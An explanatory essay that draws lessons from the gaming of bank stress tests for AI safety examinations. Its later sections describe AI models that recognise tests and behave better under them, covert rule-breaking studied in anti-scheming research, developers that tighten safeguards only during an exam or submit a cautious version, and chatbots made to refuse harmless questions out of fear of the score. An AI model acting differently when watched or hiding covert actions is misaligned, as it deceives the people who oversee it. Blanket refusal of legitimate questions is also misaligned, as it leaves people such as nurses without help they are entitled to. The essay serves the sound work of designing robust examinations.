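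Both sides cite Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that failed in 2008. Their regulator, which had to publish its stress test, left the model's parameters unchanged for seven years while the housing market became much riskier. Barr treats this as an example of a public test becoming outdated. The institute blames poor management, and notes that the review usually cited on the subject gives the burden of disclosure only as a "potential reason". On that evidence, the institute is right that nobody has shown publication to be the cause. But a regulator will probably make fewer changes if making them is burdensome, and a duty to consult adds to the burden.

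### How the new rules limit gaming

In its October 2025 proposal, the Fed accepted that gaming would increase but, as Barr points out, did not estimate how much this would reduce banks' capital. Staff listed other drawbacks, including slower model changes and a model monoculture, in which many banks rely on the Fed's model and share its errors. They judged that better feedback, fairer treatment and easier planning outweighed the drawbacks, but nobody can check that judgement without an estimate of the effect of gaming.

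The simplest of the package's practical defences is an earlier date for the snapshot of banks' portfolios. The Fed proposed moving it from 31 December to 30 September, so that it would still come before banks see even a draft of the scenario.

A second defence applies to banks with large trading desks, which can change their positions within days. Under the final rules, as Bao describes them, the Fed will test these banks against two market shocks and count whichever causes the larger loss. A trade that gains in one shock may lose in the other, so a cheap hedge against a single predicted crash becomes less useful. The Fed also varies the date on which the shock hits, without telling banks beforehand, and it proposed to choose from a wider range of dates.

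These measures hide the timing and some of the content of one year's test. They do much less to stop a bank from studying the equations and slowly building up the kinds of loan whose risk the equations understate. The scenario has also become easier to guess. The Fed used to publish guides for the paths of only two variables, unemployment and house prices. The proposal added seven more, including share prices and commercial property prices. A bank can use these guides to predict much of next year's scenario.

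### When secrecy backfires

Secrecy can make banks too careful, as Leitner and Williams (2020) point out in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank that doesn't know how the Fed will judge an investment may avoid a useful one for fear of failing the test. But disclosure leads to gaming, and which problem is worse depends on the circumstances.

A toy case, with invented numbers and much simpler than their model, shows how this works. A bank has two possible investments.

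| Investment | Gain to the bank | Gain to society | Chance that the Fed's model passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Bad | 6 | −8 | 0.3 |

The model is imperfect, so it sometimes fails the good investment and sometimes passes the bad one. If an investment fails the test, the bank has to undo it and pay a penalty. Once it is undone, nobody gains or loses anything from the investment itself.

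If the Fed publishes its model, the bank checks each investment in advance and makes it only if it will pass. It never pays the penalty. Society gets the good investment 70% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6

Now suppose that the model is secret and failing costs the bank 20. The bank has to weigh its possible gain against the penalty:

good investment: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1

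bad investment: 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 20 = −12.2

The bank makes the good investment and skips the bad one, and society gets 0.7 × 10 = 7. Secrecy works here because the bank knows which investment is good, the Fed doesn't, and fear of the penalty makes the bank act on what it knows.

If the penalty for failing is 40, the good investment is worth 7 − 12 = −5 to the bank, so the bank makes neither investment and society gets nothing. If the penalty is only 2, both investments are worth making, and society gets 4.6, the same as with a public model. In this example, keeping the model secret is better for society than disclosing it only when the penalty is between about 2.6 and 23.3.

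Leitner and Williams (2017) reach a similar result in an earlier version of the paper, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. When failing a bank is also costly for society, secrecy can be the wrong choice if the bank's own cost of failing is very high or very low. In the toy case, if every failed test costs society 1, the secret model with a penalty of 2 is worth 4.6 − 1 = 3.6, because on average one of the two investments fails. The public model is still worth 4.6, because the bank never submits an investment that would fail.

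A regulator who wants to keep the model secret can try making the test easier. Suppose this raises the pass rates to 0.9 for the good investment and 0.5 for the bad one, with the penalty still at 40. The good investment is now worth 9 − 4 = 5 to the bank, and the bad one is worth 3 − 20 = −17, so the bank makes only the good one and society gets 9, the best result so far. But this depends on how much the bank gains from the bad investment when it passes. If that gain were 50 instead of 6, the bank would make the bad investment too, society's gain would fall to 5, and publishing the easier model would do just as well. The published version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), likewise finds that some disclosure may still be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk.

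The regulator can publish part of its model rather than all or none of it. In the toy case with a penalty of 40, if the Fed publishes only the part that covers the good investment, the bank makes that investment whenever it will pass and still won't gamble on the other, so society gets 7. It is hard to find a part of the model that guides useful decisions without also showing banks how to pass with bad ones.

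### What to reveal about an AI test

Standards and questions are easier to separate in an AI examination than in a bank stress test. The Fed's equations contain both, but an AI examiner can publish a standard, such as what counts as usable help with a cyberattack, and withhold the prompts that test for it.

| Part of the test | What a developer could do with it | What an attacker could do with it | When to publish |
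|---|---|---|---|
| Threat categories | Strengthen the system in those areas | Very little | Before the test |
| Scoring rule | Learn where the line is, and stay just inside it | Little, except with weapons | Before the test, with weapons rules in outline |
| Sample items | Check that its system works with the test equipment | Little, if the attacks are old | Before the test |
| Full attack set | Block those exact prompts | Use whatever still works | Not before the test |
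| Retired attack sets | Train on them, and check the grading | Try them on older or copied models | After repairs, without the most dangerous items |

Publishing the threat categories encourages developers to concentrate on them, but the examiner presumably chose those categories because they matter. The examiner can also announce that part of the test will cover unnamed threats, so that developers can't safely ignore them.

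Keeping the scoring rule secret would do the most damage. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is dangerous. The answer is useful, but an examiner might count it as help with poisoning. If the developer doesn't know how the answer will be scored, and a poor result could keep its product off the market, the safe course is to make the chatbot refuse everyone who asks. The developer is then in the same position as the bank with a penalty of 40. If the examiner published a rule that giving information printed on a medicine's packet is not a breach, the chatbot could answer the nurse.

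Developers could also game a published rule. If a response counts as a breach only when it contains every step of a phishing attack, a developer could train its model to give nine steps out of ten. This is much like lending to people just above a credit-score boundary, and the remedy is similar. The examiner should have people read the responses that narrowly passed, and change the rule if they are nearly as useful to a criminal as the ones that counted as breaches.

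Grading rules about weapons need an exception to advance disclosure. A grader needs a list of the steps that matter to decide whether instructions for a nerve agent would work, and that list is itself part of the instructions. The examiner could publish the general standard and let independent experts with security clearance review the rest. Withholding the details would satisfy even Guynn's strict test for secrecy, since the harm from publishing them is specific and serious.

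The examiner should release a few sample items in advance so that developers can find technical faults that could be mistaken for safety. For example, an AI agent that can't open the examiner's test mailbox will never obey a malicious email in it, and could get a perfect score by doing nothing. The samples should not count toward the score.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the full attack set than it was for the Fed's equations. To exploit an equation, a bank has to move billions of dollars of lending, which takes time and shows up in the data it sends to its supervisor. A developer can add a list of prompts to its training data in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company will see it. A developer also needs the attack set less than a bank needed the equations, because it can learn what standard it has to meet from the scoring rule, while a bank couldn't learn its standard without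 the equations.

Once an examiner uses a secret set of attack prompts, the developer can read them in its logs, unless logging is turned off. An examiner who uses the same prompts on one company in March and another in June is relying on the first company not to share them, and on neither company having seen them in an earlier test. Testing every company in the same week, or drawing different prompts for each from a large pool, reduces the risk.

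Using live attackers avoids much of this problem. Skilled people invent their attacks during the examination, in response to what the system does, so there is no list to leak beforehand. For that part of the test, the examiner can safely publish how many people will take part, how long they will have and what access they will get.

An AI examiner can answer the banks' complaint about accuracy by publishing attack sets after retiring them. Outsiders can then read last year's prompts and grades and look for mistakes, unrealistic attacks, or prompts that happened to suit one company's system. The Fed can't do the same with its model, because next year's model will be mostly the same as this year's. An AI examiner can replace its prompts, but if it only rewords the old ones, publishing them gives away much of the next test.

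The examiner should choose the publication date before the test, or it will be tempted to hold back a set that makes its own grading look bad. It should not publish attacks that still work or anything useful for building weapons, however old, because downloaded copies of earlier models may never be repaired.

### Who should comment, and on what

The Fed distinguishes material changes from routine updates, and an AI examiner could do the same. It would consult the public on new threat categories. It would also consult on changes to the scoring rule, because otherwise it could turn a good result into a bad one without explanation. It could replace prompts within a category at any time, since having to consult on each new attack would keep the test behind current dangers.

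The Fed judges whether a change is material by applying it to the previous year's scenario and data. An AI examiner could do this by regrading stored conversations. Suppose last year's rule counted any agreement to help as a breach, and a proposed new rule counts only instructions that would actually work. If 80 of 1,000 stored conversations are breaches under the old rule and 50 are under the new one, the attack success rate falls from 8% to 5% although no system has changed. If the examiner's threshold for a material change is one percentage point, this change needs public comment. The examiner should publish both rates in any case, or readers will mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

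The ratchet that worries Barr could also occur in AI testing. A developer will appeal when the examiner wrongly marks a harmless answer as a breach, but has no reason to report a harmful answer that the examiner passed. If the examiner corrects only the mistakes that developers report, measured attack success rates will drift down every year. The examiner can counter this by having outside reviewers check a random sample of passed answers, using the same standard as for appeals. If they found 12 breaches in a sample of 400, that would mean about 3% of all passed answers were breaches. Correcting for these could change the attack success rate more than all the appeals combined, because most systems pass far more attempts than they fail.

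## Detecting and deterring gaming

A firm can game a test by manipulating the data it submits, the measurement date, its own model, or the version of the product the examiner sees. To detect any of these, the examiner changes something the firm was relying on, such as the date or the scorer, and checks whether the result gets worse.

| What the firm manipulates | In a bank stress test | In an AI examination | Sign of gaming |
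|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reports its loans as safer than they are | Grades its own test results too leniently | Others who assess the same items find more risk |
| Date | Sells risky securities just before the snapshot | Tightens safeguards only while the test is running | Results are worse on dates the firm couldn't predict |
| Its own model | Changes its loss model to suit the new scenario | Changes its grading program to suit the new system | The old model gives a worse result on the same material |
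| Version | No close equivalent, since a bank has only one balance sheet | Submits a version that customers won't get | The product on sale scores worse than the one tested |

Most of the evidence about data, dates and models comes from banks. The best-documented AI case involves versions.

### Checking what firms report

Banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they have to hold. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) reviews several studies of whether banks understate this risk. In Germany, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that loans made under rules based on the banks' own models carried lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. In the United States, Plosser and Santos studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, and found that banks short of capital tended to underestimate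 the risk.

A shared loan makes a good check because every lender is rating the same borrower. If weak banks consistently rate such loans as safer than strong banks do, the difference can't come from the borrower.

An AI examiner can run a similar check by having the developer and an independent grader score the same 500 responses. Suppose the developer counts 10 breaches and the independent grader counts 30, with 8 in common. They disagree on 24 responses, 22 of them in the developer's favour. If both were applying the same rule and making honest mistakes, the disagreements would usually split more evenly. A sincere but lenient reading of the rule could produce this split without any gaming, so someone still has to read the 22 responses.

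The check covers only the responses the examiner receives. If the developer ran the tests itself, the examiner should draw the sample from the complete logs, because omitting bad conversations would improve the score as much as misgrading them.

### Dressing up for the snapshot

On 23 October 2013 the ECB announced that it would review the assets of 130 large banks to prepare for the 2014 stress test. The review would examine each bank's holdings on 31 December, so the banks had about ten weeks' notice. *Stressed Banks* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2020) used German supervisors' records of individual securities and loans to compare reviewed banks with those too small for the review.

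Reviewed banks cut their holdings of the riskiest securities, low-rated bonds with many years to run, by 26% relative to other banks. They cut their riskiest lending by only about 3%. A loan is harder to get out of than a bond, which a bank can sell in minutes. Investment funds, which faced no such review, bought the securities the banks sold.

After the review ended in July 2014, the banks bought risky securities until their holdings were back at the earlier level. Their lending to risky firms did not fully recover. So the review made banks' lending safer, but the change in their securities was mostly for show. To rule out ordinary year-end adjustments, Abbassi and colleagues looked at the last quarters of 2012 and 2014, when no review was coming, and found no such effect. It appeared again in 2015, before the next stress test.

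*Gaming the Test* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) found similar behaviour before the European tests of 2021 and 2023. Tested banks' capital ratios rose by 0.2 percentage points relative to untested banks in the quarter before the test, then fell back while the test was under way. Ratios rose beforehand by about 2 percentage points among the 25% of banks that went on to lose the most capital in the test, but did not rise significantly among the 25% that lost the least.

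The weaker banks achieved this 2-point rise in their capital ratios mainly by cutting their risk-weighted assets by about 5%. But a 5% cut would lift a capital ratio of 18%, the sample average, to only 18.9%, less than half of that rise, so the two estimates aren't quite consistent. The tested banks were also typically about twenty times as large as the untested banks the researchers matched them with.

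Barbieri and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the banks that dressed up their ratios most still did badly, but they chose this group by its results. A weak bank that dressed up successfully would have escaped the bottom quarter and not been counted. Their better evidence is that banks that had done badly in the previous test also raised their ratios before the next one, by up to 2 points, and half of the bottom quarter in 2021 was there again in 2023.

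Dressing up also weakened the tested banks' liquidity. During the same months, their liquidity coverage ratio, which compares cash and easily sold assets with a month of outflows in a crisis, fell by about 30%. The stress test measures capital and largely leaves out liquidity. An AI examiner could look for similar side effects by tracking a few behaviours that don't count towards the score, such as how often a chatbot refuses harmless questions. If refusals jump during the examination and drop afterwards, the developer has probably tightened the system temporarily.

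The American evidence is more ambiguous. According to Sahin (2020), Cornett and co-authors found that banks in the Fed's tests lowered their dividends significantly more than other banks did. Barbieri and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that banks made temporary changes to improve their reported figures. But a bank that pays a lower dividend has more capital, at least until it pays the money out, so the dividend cuts alone don't show gaming.

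Banks also make their balance sheets look better for routine regulatory reports. In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Waibel used records of individual transactions and found that banks substantially cut back their repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds, around the dates when regulators take their measurements.

The usual remedy is to measure on dates that the firm can't predict. A bank supervisor could even choose the date afterwards, since banks keep records of what they hold and can't change their past holdings. An AI examiner normally can't attack last month's version of a chatbot, so it would have to test the live product on random days, using ordinary customer accounts.

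Suppose an announced examination produces 20 breaches in 1,000 attempts, while similar attacks on randomly chosen days before and after it produce 50 in 1,000. The difference between 2% and 5% is nearly four times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. With only 100 attempts in each group, the same difference could easily arise by chance.

Testing on random dates stops working if the developer can tell the examiner's accounts from its customers'. It also suits automated attacks much better than teams of human experts. A difference in results between two dates may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty update, so the examiner should ask for the product's change log before accusing anyone.

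### Changing the model to fit the test

European banks can change the models they use from one stress test to the next. Niepmann and Stebunovs, two economists at the Federal Reserve, looked for signs that 50 banks had done this to their advantage between 2014 and 2016. They used the projected loss rates that the EBA publishes for each bank, by country and type of borrower, to estimate how each bank's model turned economic growth, unemployment and inflation into losses. They could then calculate what the 2014 models would have projected in the 2016 test, and vice versa.

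| Projected loan losses, all 50 banks | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| With the 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Each year's models produced the lowest losses on that year's test. If the banks had simply become more optimistic, the 2016 models would have produced lower losses on both tests. Projected losses in 2016 would have been a third higher with the old models. *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) puts the figure at around 28%, which appears to be the same gap measured in logarithms.

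The model changes helped most at the banks for which the 2016 scenario would otherwise have been toughest. They also helped more in countries where a bank had more of its lending, where a lower loss rate would most improve its overall result. After adjusting for changes in loan risk, the average saving was 1.7% of a bank's common equity, and the average for the ten banks that gained most was 15%. For a bank with a starting capital ratio of 12%, those savings are worth about 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points before tax.

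The method may explain some of this pattern. A formula that fits one recession will make bigger errors when applied to another, and in this kind of formula an upward error adds more to losses than an equal downward error subtracts. Old models would then tend to produce higher losses on new scenarios even without gaming.

The link between tougher scenarios and helpful model changes has a related weakness, because both measures depend on the same estimate of what a bank's 2014 model would have projected for the 2016 recession. If that estimate is too high, the scenario looks tougher and the model change looks more helpful than they were. Niepmann and Stebunovs got similar results when they compared the models under 2014 conditions, so errors in the estimate probably don't explain the whole link.

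In *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, Kok (2018) repeated the analysis at the ECB for a different set of euro area banks and found the same pattern, but it was less robust. The published projections include changes that supervisors asked for, so he also tested the banks' first submissions, which better reflect the banks' own models. The effect was larger in two of his four versions. In the other two it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

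Kok then counted only changes in how strongly a bank's losses responded to the economy, not changes in their general level. He tried six combinations of economic variables. The gaming effect appeared with one, was inconclusive with three, and was reversed with two. He sympathised with the conclusion that banks had acted strategically, but doubted that the evidence could firmly support it.

A backtest of the European exercises is more favourable to the banks. *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, used the banks' projections to estimate how sensitive each bank was to the economy. It then applied those estimates to what the economy actually did and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The projections predicted real losses well and showed no bias on average. The version published by France's bank supervisor, *Back-testing European stress tests*,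 also found no bias between banks of different sizes or types of owner, but found some evidence that banks in certain countries had understated their exposure.

This is good evidence that the projections had some value, but it doesn't rule out gaming by the banks. The backtest covers the tests of 2011 and 2014, before the model changes that Niepmann and Stebunovs describe. It also compares projections with outcomes in an economy much healthier than the severe scenario, and a model can be accurate in ordinary years but too optimistic about a crash. Niepmann and Stebunovs themselves found that the 2016 models predicted actual losses about as well as the 2014 models. Banks with thin capital had improved their models, perhaps because supervisors were watching them more closely, while some stronger banks' models had become worse.

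The claim that banks haven't gamed the tests substantially is about right for the average bank but probably wrong for some. Window dressing before the test and changing models each seem to have improved capital ratios by about 0.2 percentage points on average. At the banks that did the most of either, the improvement was about 2 points, most of the 2.5-point minimum buffer the Fed requires. An examiner who looks only at the industry average could easily miss gaming on that scale.

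### Taking the scoring away from the firm

A 2019 ECB article acknowledges that the European method may be "prone to 'gaming'". Niepmann and Stebunovs think the American method leaves less room for gaming, because a bank can change its assets but not the Fed's equations.

Where developers grade their own systems, an AI examiner can borrow the economists' method of swapping models between years. Suppose a developer's new grading program finds breaches in 3% of this year's responses, and last year's program finds them in 6% of the same responses. The new program may be better, which the examiner can check by running both programs on last year's responses. If the new one again finds about half as many breaches, it is either more lenient or more accurate in general, and people can read a sample of the responses to decide which. If the gap appears only in this year's responses, the developer has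 probably fitted the grading to the new system.

Independent scoring is safer, but an independent scorer may have interests of its own. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about private evaluators, which rank AI models without fully disclosing their methods. One of its examples is Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers. In June 2025 Meta, whose models Scale had ranked, bought 49% of the company. A competitor of Meta could reasonably object to Scale's rankings even without suspecting it of cheating.

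A public examiner can also have reasons to bias its results. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite work by Bird and colleagues suggesting that the Fed skewed its published stress-test results, upwards to support large banks and downwards to discipline poorly capitalised ones. To guard against this, an examiner can have a second team regrade a random sample of responses without knowing which company's system produced each one.

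### Submitting the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popularity. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site uses these votes to score each model. The scores measure preference rather than safety, but companies advertise their rankings, so they have a reason to game them.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw any scores they didn't like. In the extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Private testing is useful, since examiners want developers to find and repair weaknesses. But publishing only the best score is misleading, because that score is partly luck.

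Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a system that has a true attack success rate of 5%, and the examiner makes 400 attempts on each. The scores would typically range from about 3% to 7%. The developer could publish only the best score, about 3%, without having made the system any safer. If the examiner retested that copy, it would probably score about 5%. Real versions differ, so the one with the best score may be safer than the rest, but that score will still tend to understate its true attack success rate.

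Registering every submission prevents most selective reporting. Before a test starts, the developer records which version it is submitting, and the examiner later publishes the number of versions tested and all their scores. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason, so that a drug company can't run ten trials and publish only the two that worked. A register won't include tests that a developer ran privately. The examiner can limit their effect by having the developer choose its final version first, then scoring that version with new attacks and ignoring earlier scores.

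Registration also wouldn't have prevented the best-known problem with Llama 4, which was that the version with the high score wasn't the one Meta released. In April 2025 Meta announced that an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena. Meta had tuned this version for conversation and said so in the announcement. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when the site tested it.

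The two versions had the same name and were presumably similar, yet the one released to customers ranked about thirty places below the experimental one. Examiners should look for a drop like this when they test the product that customers use. It doesn't prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone, since Meta had disclosed that the higher-ranked version was experimental. But a customer who relied on the ranking would still have been misled.

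A developer could game a safety examination by submitting a cautious version of its model and selling a more permissive one. The remedy is to test the deployed version, with the same standing instructions, filters and connections to other software that customers get. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the examiner can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested file with that of the released one. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the examiner has to rely on the developer's records or compare the two versions' behaviour.

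But testing only the deployed version would miss some dangers. An examiner who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon may need a copy without the safeguards, which no customer is supposed to have. Many products also have more than one deployed version, because a bank and a school may use the same model with different instructions and filters. The examiner could test both the most common configuration and the least protected one that the developer allows, and publish both results.

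### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bank's loan book, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being examined, and it may then behave better than it would with a customer. This can distort a result even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They asked models to estimate the chance that each of 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from ordinary use, was a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time. People would do so about 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Models and people both did better when the AI was acting as an agent than when it was chatting. Models have become much more capable since, so 83% is probably too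 low for the best current ones.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

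A small calculation shows how much this could distort an attack success rate. Suppose a model recognises 60% of an examiner's conversations as tests. It complies with 1% of the harmful requests in those conversations and 6% of the harmful requests in the rest:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%

If the model never suspects that an actual criminal is an examiner, the rate in real use is 6%, twice the published figure.

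The examiner can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by comparing results from obviously artificial tests with results from tests built on real customers' tasks, used with the customers' permission and without their personal details. If both sets are equally dangerous and difficult but the model complies more often in the realistic tests, it is probably treating tests differently. Matching the difficulty is hard, though, and the comparison fails if the model also recognises the realistic tests, because it would then behave well in both.

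Examiners can check the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and count those conversations separately, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Penalising such remarks would encourage developers to train models not to make them, and examiners would lose one of the few available signs. It is better to publish the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a test next to the attack success rate, and to treat a high share as a reason to doubt that rate.

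### Testing again after release

German banks bought back their risky securities after the review ended, and only researchers who kept watching could see it. An AI examiner should likewise retest some months after the release, without announcing the date. This is the best single check because it can catch several kinds of gaming, including a temporary safeguard, a lucky score and a tested version that never reached customers.

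A worse result on the second test doesn't prove gaming, because attackers improve. The examiner can separate the effect of better attacks from the effect of product changes by keeping a copy of the system it originally tested. Suppose 4% of attacks succeeded in the original test. Six months later, the examiner tries new attacks on both the old copy and the current product, and 9% succeed against the copy and 11% against the product. The 5-point rise for the copy comes from better attacks, since the copy hasn't changed. The other 2 points come from changes to the product.

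Those 2 points may still have an innocent explanation. The developer may have added a useful feature that created a new weakness, or relaxed a filter because it was blocking nurses' questions about medicines. A developer who had planned to loosen the safeguards after the examination would produce the same 2-point difference, but the timing helps to tell these cases apart. If the rate jumps within days of the examination ending, and does so again after the next one, an innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe.

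The method works only if the old copy is the one the examiner tested. The developer has an interest in the comparison, so an outside custodian should hold the copy, or at least its digital fingerprint, from the day of the first test. The examiner should also save the standing instructions, the filters and any connected software, because a model without them is a different product. The examiner can't store outside services, such as a search engine the agent used, and some of them will have changed by the second test.

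Publishing the first result and the retest side by side would also help deter gaming. A developer has less to gain from a rate of 3% on the first test if it expects customers to see the rate rise to 8% on the retest.

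## Keeping the test broad and up to date

Retesting a system after its release shows whether a good result lasts, but only for the dangers the examiner thought to include. Even an honest firm can remain weak against other dangers if it prepares only for the test.

Suppose two developers each have 100 days of safety work to divide among four kinds of attack. Each kind starts with a 16% success rate, and every 25 days of work on a kind halves its rate. The examination covers only two of the four.

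| How the developer spends 100 days | Two tested kinds | Two untested kinds | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days on each kind | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 50 days on each tested kind | 4% | 16% | 10% |

The second developer's published rate is half the first's, but its system is less safe overall. All of its improvements are real, so the examiner would find no gaming. The example slightly overstates the problem, since work on one kind of attack often helps with others. But the longer a test stays the same, the more confident developers can be that untested kinds of attack will never count.

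A fixed test also misses whatever its designers left out or failed to foresee. Bank supervisors have three expensive examples.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a model nobody updated

By mid-2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate the two companies and directed it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The rule took nearly ten years to write. When it took effect in 2002, three economists concluded, in a series published by Fannie Mae, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

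By their reported figures, both companies passed with capital to spare in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt OFHEO's model of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages to find out what went wrong. These mortgages made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, while borrowers' behaviour changed. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%, and by the end of 2008 they were sixteen times as likely.

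The researchers then gave the old model the true path of house prices and interest rates, so any remaining error had to come from the model. For 2007 and 2008, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual figures were 2% and 2.5%. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half.

They also reran the stress test with OFHEO's own recession scenario and three versions of the model. The companies' legal minimum for this kind of risk was 0.45% of the loans.

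| Version of the model | Projected losses first exceed the minimum | Projected losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | July–September 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | October–December 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The original model's warning came in the same quarter as the takeover. Among the extra variables, local unemployment and local house prices helped more than credit scores, which added little even though they had become standard in the industry.

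OFHEO's scenario was also mild. In it, house prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell by 11% from their peak. Actual prices fell by almost 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues criticise the early rise in the scenario, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, but they don't blame OFHEO for missing the size of the crash, which surprised nearly everyone. With the actual path of prices and the best version of the model, projected losses would have passed the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

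Even that version had a serious gap because it covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Government auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave future lending out, since any assumption about it would be speculative. An AI examiner has the same difficulty with features that a developer hasn't built yet.

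Opponents and supporters of publishing the Fed's model both cite this case, but Frame and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully support either side. They consider public comment normal and see little harm in publication itself. They think the bigger obstacle was a legal requirement that anyone with the right data be able to reproduce the results. OFHEO took this to mean it had to publish every equation and parameter, and the test became a compliance exercise. The companies had less reason to invest in managing their own risks and could take on risks that the model measured badly.

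Politics mattered too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget was made conditional on replacing its director. OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so the procedure didn't rule out changes. It seems more likely that the agency lacked the political strength to make changes that would have cost the companies money, though a single case isn't enough to separate the effects of procedure and politics.

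### Europe: leaving out a government default

In July 2010, during a government debt crisis, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Only seven fell below the pass mark, with a combined shortfall of just €3.5 billion. The pass mark was a 6% capital ratio, based on a broader measure of capital than the one used today.

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the 2010 EU stress test. AIB (2010) announced that it had exceeded the threshold in every scenario. By November both banks were waiting for bailouts, as Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported.

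Critics focused on how the supervisors had treated government bonds. According to the Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), banks had to apply a markdown, or "haircut", of 23.1% to Greek bonds, 12.8% to Irish bonds and 4.7% to German bonds. But the haircuts applied only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which holds assets the bank expects to sell soon. Banks keep most of their government bonds in the banking book, which holds assets they plan to keep until they are repaid. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, put the share outside trading books at 90%.

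A bank with €10 billion of Greek bonds, divided in that proportion, would have marked down only €1 billion of them and recorded a loss of €231 million. The same haircut on the whole holding would have cost it €2.31 billion. The bank could lose money on the other €9 billion only if Greece defaulted, and the supervisors had excluded defaults. The European Central Bank's vice-president, Vítor Constâncio, said that including one would have been "self-contradictory", according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. European governments were promising that no member state would default, so their supervisors could hardly publish a test that assumed one. In March 2012 Greece's private creditors gave up more than half the face value of their bonds.

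But treating government bonds more harshly would probably not have exposed the two Irish banks' problems, which came mainly from property loans and from withdrawals by depositors and lenders. The committee had not tested liquidity directly.

The 2011 test was tougher. Banks also had to set money aside for government bonds in the banking book, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). On their end-2010 figures, 20 of the 90 banks with published results fell below the new 5% pass mark. When the authority counted capital that banks raised in early 2011, the number fell to eight, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The test still assumed that no member state would default.

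The European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU bodies perform, later listed banks that had passed:

| Bank | Result in the July 2011 test | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dexia (Belgium and France) | Ranked 13th safest of 91 | Three governments agreed in October 2011 to restructure it and guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding |
| Bankia (Spain) | 5.4% at its lowest | The government nationalised it in May 2012, and it asked for €19 billion |
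| SNS (Netherlands) | 7% at the end of 2012 | The government nationalised it in early 2013 |
| NLB and NKBM (Slovenia) | No shortfall | The government put in €2.4 billion at the end of 2013 |

Dexia is the most damaging case, because it needed rescuing within three months. The Slovenian banks' trouble at the end of 2013 is much weaker evidence about the test, because the scenario ended in 2012. The auditors point out that nobody had checked the quality of the banks' loans. This matters because no scenario, however severe, gives a sound result if the starting figures are wrong. Bankia, for example, reported a profit of €309 million for 2011, which became a loss of €4.3 billion when it restated its accounts.

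The supervisors partly made up for leaving a government default out of the test by publishing each bank's holdings of government bonds, country by country. An analyst who expected Greece to repay only half its debt could then work out every bank's loss with simple arithmetic. An AI examiner under similar political pressure can't copy this so easily, because nobody can calculate how a chatbot would have responded to an attack that the examiner left out.

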